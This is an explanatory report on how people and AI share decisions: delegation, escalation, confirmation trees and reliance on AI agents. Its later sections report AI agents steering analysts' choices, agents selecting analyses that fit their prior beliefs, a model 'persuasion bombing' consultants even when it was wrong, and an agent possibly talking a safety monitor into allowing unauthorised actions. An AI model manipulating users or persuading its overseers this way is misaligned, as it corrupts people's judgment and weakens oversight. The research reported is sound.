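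The pair outperformed the AI alone only when the AI delegated to people. Since the AI alone was better than people alone, this is full complementarity, meaning that the pair did better than either could separately. The AI benefited even from working with people who performed poorly. According to *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, a seminar abstract about an earlier version of the study, people who could delegate to the AI did better than unaided people but still worse than the AI alone.

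A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the combined result if she is more accurate on the cases the AI is unsure about. Suppose the AI classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. It gets 67 of the 70 it is confident about, but only 13 of the other 30. If it passes those 30 to a person who gets 18 right, the total rises to 85, even if she would get only 70 right classifying all 100 herself.

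It is harder for her to gain by delegating to the AI. If she hands over 30 images at random, she gets about 49 of her remaining 70 right and the AI gets about 24 of its 30, for a total of 73. That is more than her 70 but less than the AI's 80. To do better than the AI, she has to delegate mostly the images she would get wrong. If those 30 images included 24 of her 30 errors, she would be right on 64 of the 70 she kept, and the AI would need to get only 17 of its 30 right for a total of 81.

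People in the experiment could not pick out their errors this well. According to the seminar abstract, they delegated poorly because they misjudged their own abilities and lacked a strategy. Even those who tried to delegate well often misjudged how difficult the hard images were. For example, someone who confuses two similar dog breeds may feel certain of her answer and see no reason to ask for help.

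In a Columbia Law School blog post, *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) argue that schools and universities can and should teach delegation as a skill. Another laboratory experiment, *Exploring User Heterogeneity in Human Delegation Behavior towards AI*, gives some reason to hope that it can be taught. Participants classified 100 images, and some could delegate any of the last 50. The researchers found four patterns of delegation, which differed in how accurately people assessed themselves. Some people are evidently better at this than others, but that doesn't show that training would improve the rest.

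The people and the AI also looked at the same images, whereas a manager may have information that the AI lacks. The manager may then have a good reason, which the AI cannot detect, to keep a case that the AI is confident about. A company that lets the AI choose the cases could therefore still allow managers to claim one.

Staff may not mind having an AI choose their cases. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, cites a finding by Hemmer and colleagues that delegation by an AI improved both performance and satisfaction, whether or not people knew the AI was delegating.

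### A newer test with fact-checking

No direct replication of Fügener and colleagues' comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is by Agarwal and colleagues, who revised their paper in August 2026. They asked online participants to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants could search the web, and GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

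In the first stage, everyone saw this probability for 30 statements. The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of it, which they call *V*(*x*), where *x* is the AI's probability that the statement is true. The AI alone would pick the likelier answer and be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. A designer who cares only about accuracy should therefore pass a statement to a person when

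*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

This is the earlier escalation rule when a review costs nothing. If a review has a cost, *V*(*x*) has to be larger by at least that cost divided by the cost of an error.

When the AI was confident, participants were less accurate than it was. Perfectly rational participants would have done at least as well, because they could see the AI's probability and copy its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the shortfall almost entirely to people overrating their own information, not to distrust of the AI. This overrating resembles the poor self-assessment in the image experiment.

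In the second stage, each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. In the most accurate arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing the AI's probability. Passing those cases on without the probability worked about as well. Predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy for all five arrangements, which is good evidence that designers can use such predictions to compare escalation rules before trying them.

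These results support having the AI choose the cases, but the researchers didn't test letting people choose. They also tested having a person make every decision, as a law or company policy might require. People were then more accurate when they saw the AI's probability, and a signal with only three levels was about as good as the exact number.

GPT-4o is an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement would still pass a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They calculated this from people's earlier responses, and nobody has tested it with the new model. The estimate also considers only accuracy, not the cost of reviews. If a company has to pay for reviews, full automation could easily be cheaper for a task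 like this one, where people have no private information.

### What happens to the advice that remains

When an AI abstains on some cases, people may become more or less willing to accept its advice on others. To test this, Wolczynski and colleagues recruited 600 people online, of whom 455 passed the checks for attention and understanding. Each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice.

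The AI advised one group on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was judged to be beneficial. On two of the four decisions from the third to the sixth, these participants saw only "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and it always differed from what the participant had picked.

| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
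|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The abstentions had significantly different effects on the two groups (p = 0.016). The fall among the other participants was not significant by itself, so it is unclear whether abstention discourages less confident people.

A company that tested abstention without separating the groups would probably have missed this. The confident participants made up about a quarter of the sample, and the average of the two changes, weighted by group size, is almost exactly zero.

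Abstention seems to have kept confident people from becoming less willing to accept the AI's advice, rather than making them more willing. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% when the AI always advised, and rose slightly from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes abstained. These figures come from only 182 decisions, and the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.082).

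Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's judgment with their own. When the AI abstained on some cases, confident participants reported about 20% less mental effort, while the others reported no change. But the researchers estimate that this reduction in effort accounts for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose, so most of the increase is still unexplained.

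The group with constant advice may have received more annoying advice. Every question had two equally good answers. On two decisions, only this group saw advice, and the AI recommended one of these answers even if the participant had already chosen the other. The researchers found no sign that people the AI disagreed with more often accepted less advice later. However, only 115 people in the whole experiment counted as confident, so this check could have missed a real effect.

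The AI also abstained at random, and its advice was always good. This let the researchers isolate how people react to abstention, but a real system would abstain on its hardest cases, so less confident users would lose its help when the decision was difficult. The confident participants were not necessarily experts, since confidence predicted how people responded to abstention but accuracy did not.

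Exploratory results suggest that confident participants' final answers were also more often correct when the AI sometimes abstained. This is consistent with the study's design, because the advice they accepted was never wrong.

### Paying for attention when errors are rare

The escalation rule treats the reviewer's error rate as fixed, but that rate depends on how carefully she checks. Bastani and Cachon, of the Wharton business school, have modelled what it costs to keep her attentive. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises their result as a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which more reliable AI makes human oversight more expensive.

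A simplified version shows why. Suppose a reviewer sees every recommendation, checking one properly takes effort worth €2 to her, and checking always reveals an error. Her employer can't see how hard she works, so it pays a bonus for each correct final decision. If she approves everything unread, she still earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. Checking pays only if

bonus × AI's error probability ≥ €2

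If the AI errs on 10% of cases, the bonus has to be at least €20. If it errs on 1%, the bonus has to be €200, and she collects this on every case for €2 worth of effort. A company facing such costs may reasonably delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or choose a less reliable model.

The company could instead pay only for errors that she catches. A €200 bonus on 1% of cases costs an average of €2 per case. But the company would have to check whether each override was right and penalise the wrong ones, or she could earn more by overriding at random.

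Escalating uncertain cases also helps, because the reviewer then sees cases where errors are common. If the AI is wrong on 1% of all cases but 20% of those it escalates, the required bonus falls from €200 to €10. This fits the Initiative's advice to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. If the system also withholds its recommendation, the reviewer cannot copy it. In the fact-checking experiment, withholding the recommendation on escalated cases barely reduced accuracy.

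So far this is theory. The model assumes that reviewers weigh effort against pay, but real reviewers may also check because they take pride in their work or fear blame. The Initiative concludes that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive, but the model can't establish this without data on how reviewers behave.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, measures behaviour and builds on his own model. In the model, a recruiter can either follow the AI or make an effort and be certain of finding the right answer. She makes the effort only when the AI's signal leaves her unsure. A more precise AI leaves her unsure less often, so she makes the effort less often, and overall accuracy can fall.

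The size of this fall depends on the assumption that effort always produces the right answer. That assumption implies that a recruiter with a useless AI makes perfect decisions, but the real recruiters who worked without AI were right 72.3% of the time.

In the experiment, each recruiter worked either without AI or with an AI whose stated accuracy was about 75%, 85% or almost 100%. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, and asked the recruiters to judge only maths ability. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 more that counted.

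The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, a clearly significant difference. But their decisions were not significantly more accurate (p ≈ 0.5). They scored higher with the 75% AI on a ten-point measure that also counted their confidence, at about 7.4 against 7.2, but this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time checking a better AI, but weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse.

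Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same numbers. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the AI that was 85% accurate would have been right 85% of the time. Instead, the recruiters overrode about a quarter of its recommendations and were right 74% of the time. Collins would remove the recruiters from a simple prediction task like this one.

Collins also notes that Dell'Acqua told one group he was "very pleased" with its AI's past choices and that it had made "a few mistakes", but told the other he was "pleased" and that it had made "some mistakes". This wording may have affected people more than the percentages did. If so, a company could keep its best AI and describe it more cautiously. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

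The table's 53% figure for how often recruiters followed the AI that was right 75% of the time is also puzzling. Recruiters who ignored this AI and were right 72.3% of the time would still have agreed with it on about 61% of applications, if their errors were unrelated to its errors. To agree on only 53% and still be right 75.4% of the time, they must have corrected about 95% of its errors while overriding 31% of its right recommendations. That seems unlikely for people who were wrong on more than a quarter of applications without help, so the 53% figure may be unreliable.

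The recruiters reviewed every application, including those where the AI was almost certainly right. According to their instructions, the AI's mistakes were on close calls. Escalating only the close calls would have prevented recruiters from overriding the AI on the easy applications, but they might not have judged the close calls better than the AI did. A company can test this by having recruiters decide a random sample of close calls without seeing the AI's recommendation.

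## Combining independent human and AI judgments

An AI that escalates only the cases it is unsure about will miss the errors it makes with confidence. A company can catch some of these by having a person judge every case without seeing the AI's answer and escalating the cases where the two disagree.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple way to combine independent judgments, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person independently makes the final decision. Solve's usual screening is similar, except that two people make the first judgments and meet if they disagree.

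### What the arithmetic predicts

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI, and assume for now that their errors are unrelated. For a yes/no decision, the first person and the AI are both right on *ha* of the cases. They disagree on *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a* of them, and the second person gets a share *h* of those right. Together:

accuracy = *ha* + [*h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a*]*h*

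With *h* = 0.70 and *a* = 0.80, the first person and the AI are both right on 56 of 100 cases, both wrong on 6, and disagree on 38. The second person gets 26.6 of those 38 right, so the tree is 82.6% accurate and achieves full complementarity. With *h* = 0.60, accuracy is only 74.4%, below the AI's 80%.

The reason is that the AI's answer stands unless both people reject it. The tree therefore improves on the AI when both people are right and the AI is wrong, and does worse when both people are wrong and the AI is right:

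gain over the AI = *h*²(1 − *a*) − (1 − *h*)²*a*

At *h* = 0.70 this is 9.8 − 7.2, a gain of 2.6 points. At *h* = 0.60 it is 7.2 − 12.8, a loss of 5.6 points. For the tree to beat the AI alone, people have to be right more than two thirds of the time if the AI is right 80% of the time, and more than about 81% of the time if the AI is right 95% of the time. If a company upgrades its AI but keeps the same reviewers, the tree could start to lower accuracy.

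A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the tree with a majority vote of three people. By its formulas, people who are each right 70% of the time would reach 78.4% accuracy by voting. The vote would take 242 human judgments per 100 cases, because the third person votes only if the first two disagree, while the tree would take 138.

### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

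Errors are usually related, because a misleading application can fool both a recruiter and an AI. Suppose people are still right 70% of the time overall, but 75% when the AI is right and only 50% when it is wrong. Out of 100 cases, the two people would then both reject 5 of the AI's 20 wrong answers and 5 of its 80 right ones. The tree's accuracy falls to 80%, the same as the AI's.

People also make some of the same mistakes. If the second person always made the same mistakes as the first, she would side with him in every dispute, and the tree would be no more accurate than he is alone.

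The companion paper measured these overlaps in six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. In five of them, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* likewise reports that people and AI make systematically different errors. This difference is a good reason to replace one of three human voters with an AI. In all six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a human majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone.

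### A test on ten existing datasets

To compare the tree with AI advice, Berger and colleagues simulated the tree's decisions using more than 41,000 decisions from earlier experiments, rather than having people use it. For each case, they calculated what the tree would have decided with the AI's answer and each possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. They compared these results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's recommendation.

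The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The table gives the researchers' model estimates, which differ slightly from those raw figures.

| Task | Tree's gain over AI advice, in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin cancer, smaller study | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
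| Spotting deepfake videos | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
| Skin cancer, larger study | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Judging news headlines | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

Pooling the datasets gives a gain of 4.45 points (3.7 to 5.3). This figure depends heavily on the rearrest study, which supplied more than half of the cases. The simple average of the ten gains, 3.4 points, is a better guess for a new task.

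Four of the datasets also included people who saw AI explanations, in 16 different versions. Berger and colleagues count the tree as better than these people in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. This count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In three of the 11 comparisons that favored the tree, people had seen an explanation but not the AI's recommendation, so they had no advice to follow. Of the other eight, only the comparison with dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer has an interval that excludes zero.

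All three losses come from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, and two have intervals that exclude zero. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on this task, so a second person settled disputes little better than chance. The AI was right 87% of the time. The tree's largest loss, 6 points, was to people who saw the AI's predictions and were told its accuracy.

A real tree might also perform differently from a simulated one. A first reviewer who knows that a colleague will settle disagreements may take less care. The second reviewer will know that every case she receives is disputed, which may make her more careful.

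### Why people gain less from seeing the advice

Berger and colleagues explain the tree's advantage with signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is right advice and the noise is wrong advice. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations that people accept after first disagreeing with them, and *F* the share of wrong recommendations that they accept after first disagreeing. Assuming that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, their accuracy with advice is:

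*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*aH*

Across the ten datasets, *H* was 34% and *F* was 20%. People mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the AI was right. In the tree, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disputes where the AI was right and 53% where it was wrong.

The next table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. In every row, the first person and the AI are both right on 56 of 100 cases.

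| | Correct when only the first person was right (14 cases) | Correct when only the AI was right (24 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who sees the advice | 11.2 | 8.2 | 75.4 |
| Tree, unrelated errors | 9.8 | 16.8 | 82.6 |
| Tree, observed rates for the second person | 6.6 | 17.0 | 79.6 |

The person who sees the advice is better at keeping her own right answers, but she misses about two thirds of the chances to correct her errors. Because the AI is right more often than she is, those missed chances lower her accuracy more than keeping her right answers raises it. In the last row, shared mistakes reduce the tree's accuracy to about the AI's own.

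The theory separates two causes. One is how well people distinguish right from wrong advice, measured by *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The observed rates give a *d*′ of about 0.4. The other is a general reluctance to take advice. In this example, someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 80% of the time, which is better than 75.4%, even if they could not tell good advice from bad.

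To reach 82.6%, however, she would have to discriminate better. Accepting 70% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones (a *d*′ of about 1.05) would be enough. A second person in the tree achieves the same result by being right 70% of the time, without evaluating the AI's advice.

The researchers report that their model identified the better arrangement in 37 of 41 comparisons. This result is less impressive because they estimated *H* and *F* from the same decisions that the model then predicted.

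### What the second person costs

In the last row of the table, the tree makes about 4 fewer errors per 100 cases than a person with advice but requires about 38 more reviews. At €20 per review, as in the earlier lending example, each avoided error costs about €180. That is worthwhile for a lender that loses €500 on a wrong decision.

The tree is hard to justify on cost compared with the AI alone. Even if errors were unrelated, avoiding 2.6 errors would take 138 reviews, at a cost of more than €1,000 per error avoided. A lender would choose the tree over full automation mainly if the law or its own policy required a person to approve each decision. The tree meets that requirement in one sense, because at least one person has always chosen the final answer.

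The tree's accuracy depends heavily on the second person's skill. In five datasets, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI, then compared the tree with giving the first person AI advice. When the first person came from the bottom third, the tree was 17 points more accurate if the second person came from the top third, but about 1 point less accurate if the second person also came from the bottom third. The researchers suggest saving senior staff for disputed cases.

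The true benefit is probably smaller than 17 points. The researchers ranked people on the same decisions they then used in the tree, so some of the top third had just been lucky on those cases. A company should choose its senior reviewers by their record on earlier cases.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

Another way to protect a manager's own judgment is to have her record a decision before she sees the AI's answer, then let her revise it. This doesn't require a second person, but she still has to decide whether the advice is right.

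Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, though they credit an older study with finding that people decide better when the AI's recommendation comes second. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

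When the AI was wrong, people who faced one of these three hurdles found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People without AI found it 49% of the time. Across all the questions, accuracy was almost the same with a hurdle (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%), so people who faced a hurdle must have used the AI less when it was right. They also rated the system as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. Trust in the system and willingness to use it did not differ significantly.

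These figures combine the results for the three hurdles, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second delay.

Stronger support comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Physicians who received the AI's advice after an initial diagnosis were more accurate than those who received it together with the patient's information, and those without AI were the least accurate. Physicians who diagnosed before seeing the advice studied the patient's information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They also got better at telling right advice from wrong, the skill people lacked in the comparison with the tree.

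In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) did not find the same benefit in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians. The physicians worked on complex cases and consulted a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start or after answering on their own.

| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
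| Enjoyed working with the tool | 96% | 98% |
| Would use it in their daily work | 96% | 95% |

The difference in overall score was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first than when they did (p = 0.026). The difference in time became significant, at 92 seconds, only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer seems to add about one to one and a half minutes to a ten-minute case, and physicians did not appear to mind.

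In the trial, physicians who went first pasted their answers into the tool along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the tool to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis anyway. Designers can avoid this by having the AI generate its answer before it receives the person's. Otherwise the AI may repeat the person's mistake, and the person may take its agreement as confirmation.

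The quality of the AI may explain part of the conflict over timing. In *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, an INSEAD working paper, teams made better predictions when they received an algorithm's advice early, because they were more willing to adopt it. They also spent less effort working out the problem together. When the algorithm was poor, relying on it more and thinking less lowered their performance. GPT-4 alone scored at least as high as the physicians who used it, so anything that made the physicians keep their own answers could easily have lowered their scores.

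Deciding first also doesn't guarantee that people will keep a right answer. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people to answer questions about meals for diabetics, then showed them an AI's answer without an explanation. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers, or 46%. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers, or 42%. They were no better than chance at telling when to change their minds.

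The rearrest, deepfake and smaller skin cancer studies allow a more direct comparison with the tree, because people recorded an answer before they saw the AI's advice. The tree was still about 5 points more accurate in each, although the interval for skin cancer includes zero. Having people decide first takes fewer resources, but it probably captures less of the benefit of independent judgments.

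### Which management decisions suit the tree

None of the ten datasets records a management decision. The closest are probably the rearrest predictions, which resemble hiring because they forecast a person's behaviour from a file. The method should transfer most easily to routine yes/no questions that someone can later settle, such as whether an invoice is a duplicate or an expense claim breaks the rules.

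Hiring and lending fit less well, because whether the tree helps depends on *h* and *a*, which a firm can't measure on the applicants it rejects. Funding decisions about early-stage ideas may have no single right answer. If a screener and an AI both reject an unconventional proposal, they may share a bias toward conventional ones, and the tree would drop the proposal without further review.

The formula also doesn't apply to prices or stock levels, where two people and an AI will rarely name the same number. Assigning work raises a different problem, because the best analyst for one case depends on who takes the others.

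For yes/no screening, a company can at least choose which kind of error to reduce. Berger and colleagues note in the companion paper that most AI systems produce a score, and the designer sets the cut-off between yes and no. A proposal needs a yes from only one person if the cut-off is so low that the AI passes everything, and from both people if it is so high that the AI rejects everything. Solve, where a good proposal that fails gets no second look, could set a low cut-off so that the AI passes more proposals.

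Private information is harder to handle. Suppose a manager has interviewed an applicant and wants to hire him, but the AI recommends rejection based on the résumé. If the second reviewer also sees only the résumé, she may well agree with the AI, and together they will outvote the one person who has met him. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats both people as equally accurate. One remedy is for the manager to add to the file what she learned in the interview but leave out her verdict. The second reviewer would then have the same facts and could still judge them independently.

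## Relying on an AI agent that does the analysis

To use the confirmation tree, a company needs the AI to give one answer per case, such as "hire" or "reject", that can be compared with a person's answer. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps and can write and run its own code. If a manager asks an agent whether a discount scheme worked, it decides which records to drop, which shops to compare and how to measure success before it makes a recommendation. The manager can still reject the recommendation, but a mistake may be in one of those earlier choices that she never saw.

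Suppose a farmers' cooperative will expand its advice service if the service raises productivity by at least 3%. Farms that took the advice now harvest 4% more per hectare, but they also spend 2% more per hectare, so their harvest per euro spent has risen by only about 2% (1.04 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 1.02). Both measures of productivity are reasonable, but an AI agent will recommend expansion only if it uses harvest per hectare.

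### A trial with agents that took sides

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave analysts a task much like this one. They published the results on 27 October 2026, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the 61 participants had experience in causal inference, which means working out from data what causes what. Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

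Participants evaluated a fictional advice service for farms and recommended whether to expand it. They had to decide how to measure productivity, which method of comparison to use, which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight the data. Each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and participants didn't know it favoured either. The researchers instructed the agent to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

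Because of the coin flip, an agent without influence would match the analysts' choices about half the time, even if one option were much more popular. If 80% of analysts preferred yield per hectare, an agent favouring that option would match 80% of them and an agent favouring the other would match 20%, for an average of 50%.

The actual figures, from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, were far higher:

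| Decision | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% |
| Weighting of the data | 90% |
| Method of comparison | 82% |
| Farms covered | 81% |
| Average | 86% |

On average, analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. With fifty people, chance can't explain a difference this large. If each analyst's four decisions were independent, about 55% of analysts would have sided with the agent on all four, compared with 6% if they had chosen at random.

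Some analysts stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them. People in the ten datasets from the previous section changed their answers much less readily, accepting 34% of the correct recommendations they had first disagreed with. Their questions usually had a right answer, whereas these analysts could switch without admitting a mistake.

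These rates also suggest that analysts who had not stated a preference followed the agent more often than those who had. If the agent opposed about half of the stated preferences, analysts who stated one ended up with its option about 77% of the time, the average of 94% and 60%. For the overall average to be 86%, the others must have followed it more than 86% of the time. But analysts who stated a preference first may have held stronger views anyway, so this doesn't prove that stating one makes people less likely to follow the agent.

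### The effect on the final recommendation

When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for this 18-point difference is roughly −9 to 45 points.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports the formal tests, which also included a third possible recommendation, prolonging the programme. The effect was not significant in the main analysis, which adjusts for some of the participants' characteristics (p = 0.069), but it was significant without the adjustment (p = 0.037). Both tests were one-sided, meaning that they could detect a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests, which most of the studies in earlier sections used, would roughly double these p-values, and neither result would be significant. The trial is therefore strong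 evidence that agents can change how analysts do the work, but weak evidence that this changed their recommendations.

The researchers suggest that the agent had less influence at the end because analysts by then had an estimate to compare with the cooperative's target of a 3% to 4% productivity gain. But the analysts had produced that estimate with the methods that the agent favoured. An analyst who measured the gain per hectare because of the agent, got 4% and recommended expansion might feel that she had based her recommendation only on the data.

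Afterwards, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire said the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced them about as much as it did people who credited it with the leading role. Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as those who didn't. Asking analysts how much they relied on an agent is therefore unlikely to reveal how much it affected them.

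When explaining their choices, 77% of analysts used an argument that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent as the source. The 77% includes anyone who did this in at least one answer, and some of them would probably have thought of the standard arguments themselves. Repeating an argument one has come to agree with is also not necessarily dishonest. But a manager reading such a justification would probably take it for the analyst's independent reasoning.

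### Measuring influence when neither option is wrong

The trial can't measure overreliance, because neither option was wrong. Without wrong options, the agent has no accuracy rate and the analyst has no errors to correct, so the formula from the first section can't be applied. An analyst who accepted a good argument for yield per hectare did nothing wrong, even if she would have accepted an equally good argument for yield per unit of cost.

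A coin flip still lets researchers measure how far an agent's preference moves people's choices, how often it reverses their stated preference, and whether it changes the final decision. They can count clear mistakes separately. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 without one. The median completion time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without. These comparisons are weak evidence of the agent's effect, because the people who chose to work without it had less experience on average.

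An agent's influence can mislead a company even if no individual choice is wrong. Suppose two analysts evaluate the same programme and choose between two options, both using an agent with the same preferences. If each follows the agent 86% of the time, they will make the same choice about 76% of the time. If they worked without it and found both options equally appealing, they would agree only half the time. The company might take the extra agreement as confirmation that the choice is right, although it comes from the agent's preference, which nobody at the company chose.

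Deference can do much more harm when questions have a right answer. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always answer "I don't know". Those who saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions chose that option far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

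### Where an agent's preference could come from

The Anthropic researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences and tested only one task. An ordinary agent might present both options evenly and have less influence. But other experiments suggest that agents can take sides without being told to argue for a particular method.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents the same data and question but opposing prior beliefs. The agents often reported opposite conclusions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. After exploring the data, they tended to select final analyses that supported their starting beliefs. A manager who tells her agent that she expects a programme to work may be giving it a similar starting belief.

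Telling the agent what to estimate may help. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examined how the framing of a medical question affected which analysis one model, GLM-5.2, chose. The researchers changed the prompt to make clearer which analysis they wanted, for example by stating that the goal was the total effect of an exposure on disease. The findings suggest that framing matters less when a user does this. The cooperative could likewise specify yield per hectare in advance, but it would first need to know that this choice matters.

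### Arguing with a model to check its answer

An analyst who doubts an agent's choice will probably ask it to explain. Unlike a fixed narrative explanation, the agent can respond to each objection. Research on consultants at Boston Consulting Group suggests that questioning a model can expose people to more persuasion.

Consultants used a language model to recommend strategic business decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that when they tried to validate its output, its replies appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes included large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan reports that the model's replies kept promoting its suggestions even when they were wrong.

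According to State of AI, a research summary site, the full study is *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Randazzo, Joshi, Kellogg and colleagues. MIT Sloan says it tracked 72 BCG employees, while Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, reports 244 consultants. The 72 may be a subset whose conversations the researchers analysed.

The finding shows how the model responded but doesn't by itself establish how many decisions got worse. Consultants also chose when to challenge the model, and may have done so mainly on difficult points, where a longer answer was appropriate. A model should defend its answer when it is right, but this one also did so when it was wrong.

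Suppose a consultant thinks a recommendation has a 70% chance of being right, and the model defends 90% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. If the model defends this one, the chance that the recommendation is right rises only to 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.24), or about 72%. A long and forceful defence may make her feel much surer than that. Stackpole reports that the researchers advise, among other things, validating the output away from the AI.

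Anthropic took a similar precaution in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a second model decides whether to allow or block an agent's actions. This model sees the user's messages and the action, but not the agent's account of why the action is safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise talk the second model into a bad decision. The second model did worse on a test of unauthorised actions when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions. The test doesn't show whether persuasion caused the difference, because a shorter record is also easier to read. Still, an analyst could inspect the code and data before reading the agent's summary.

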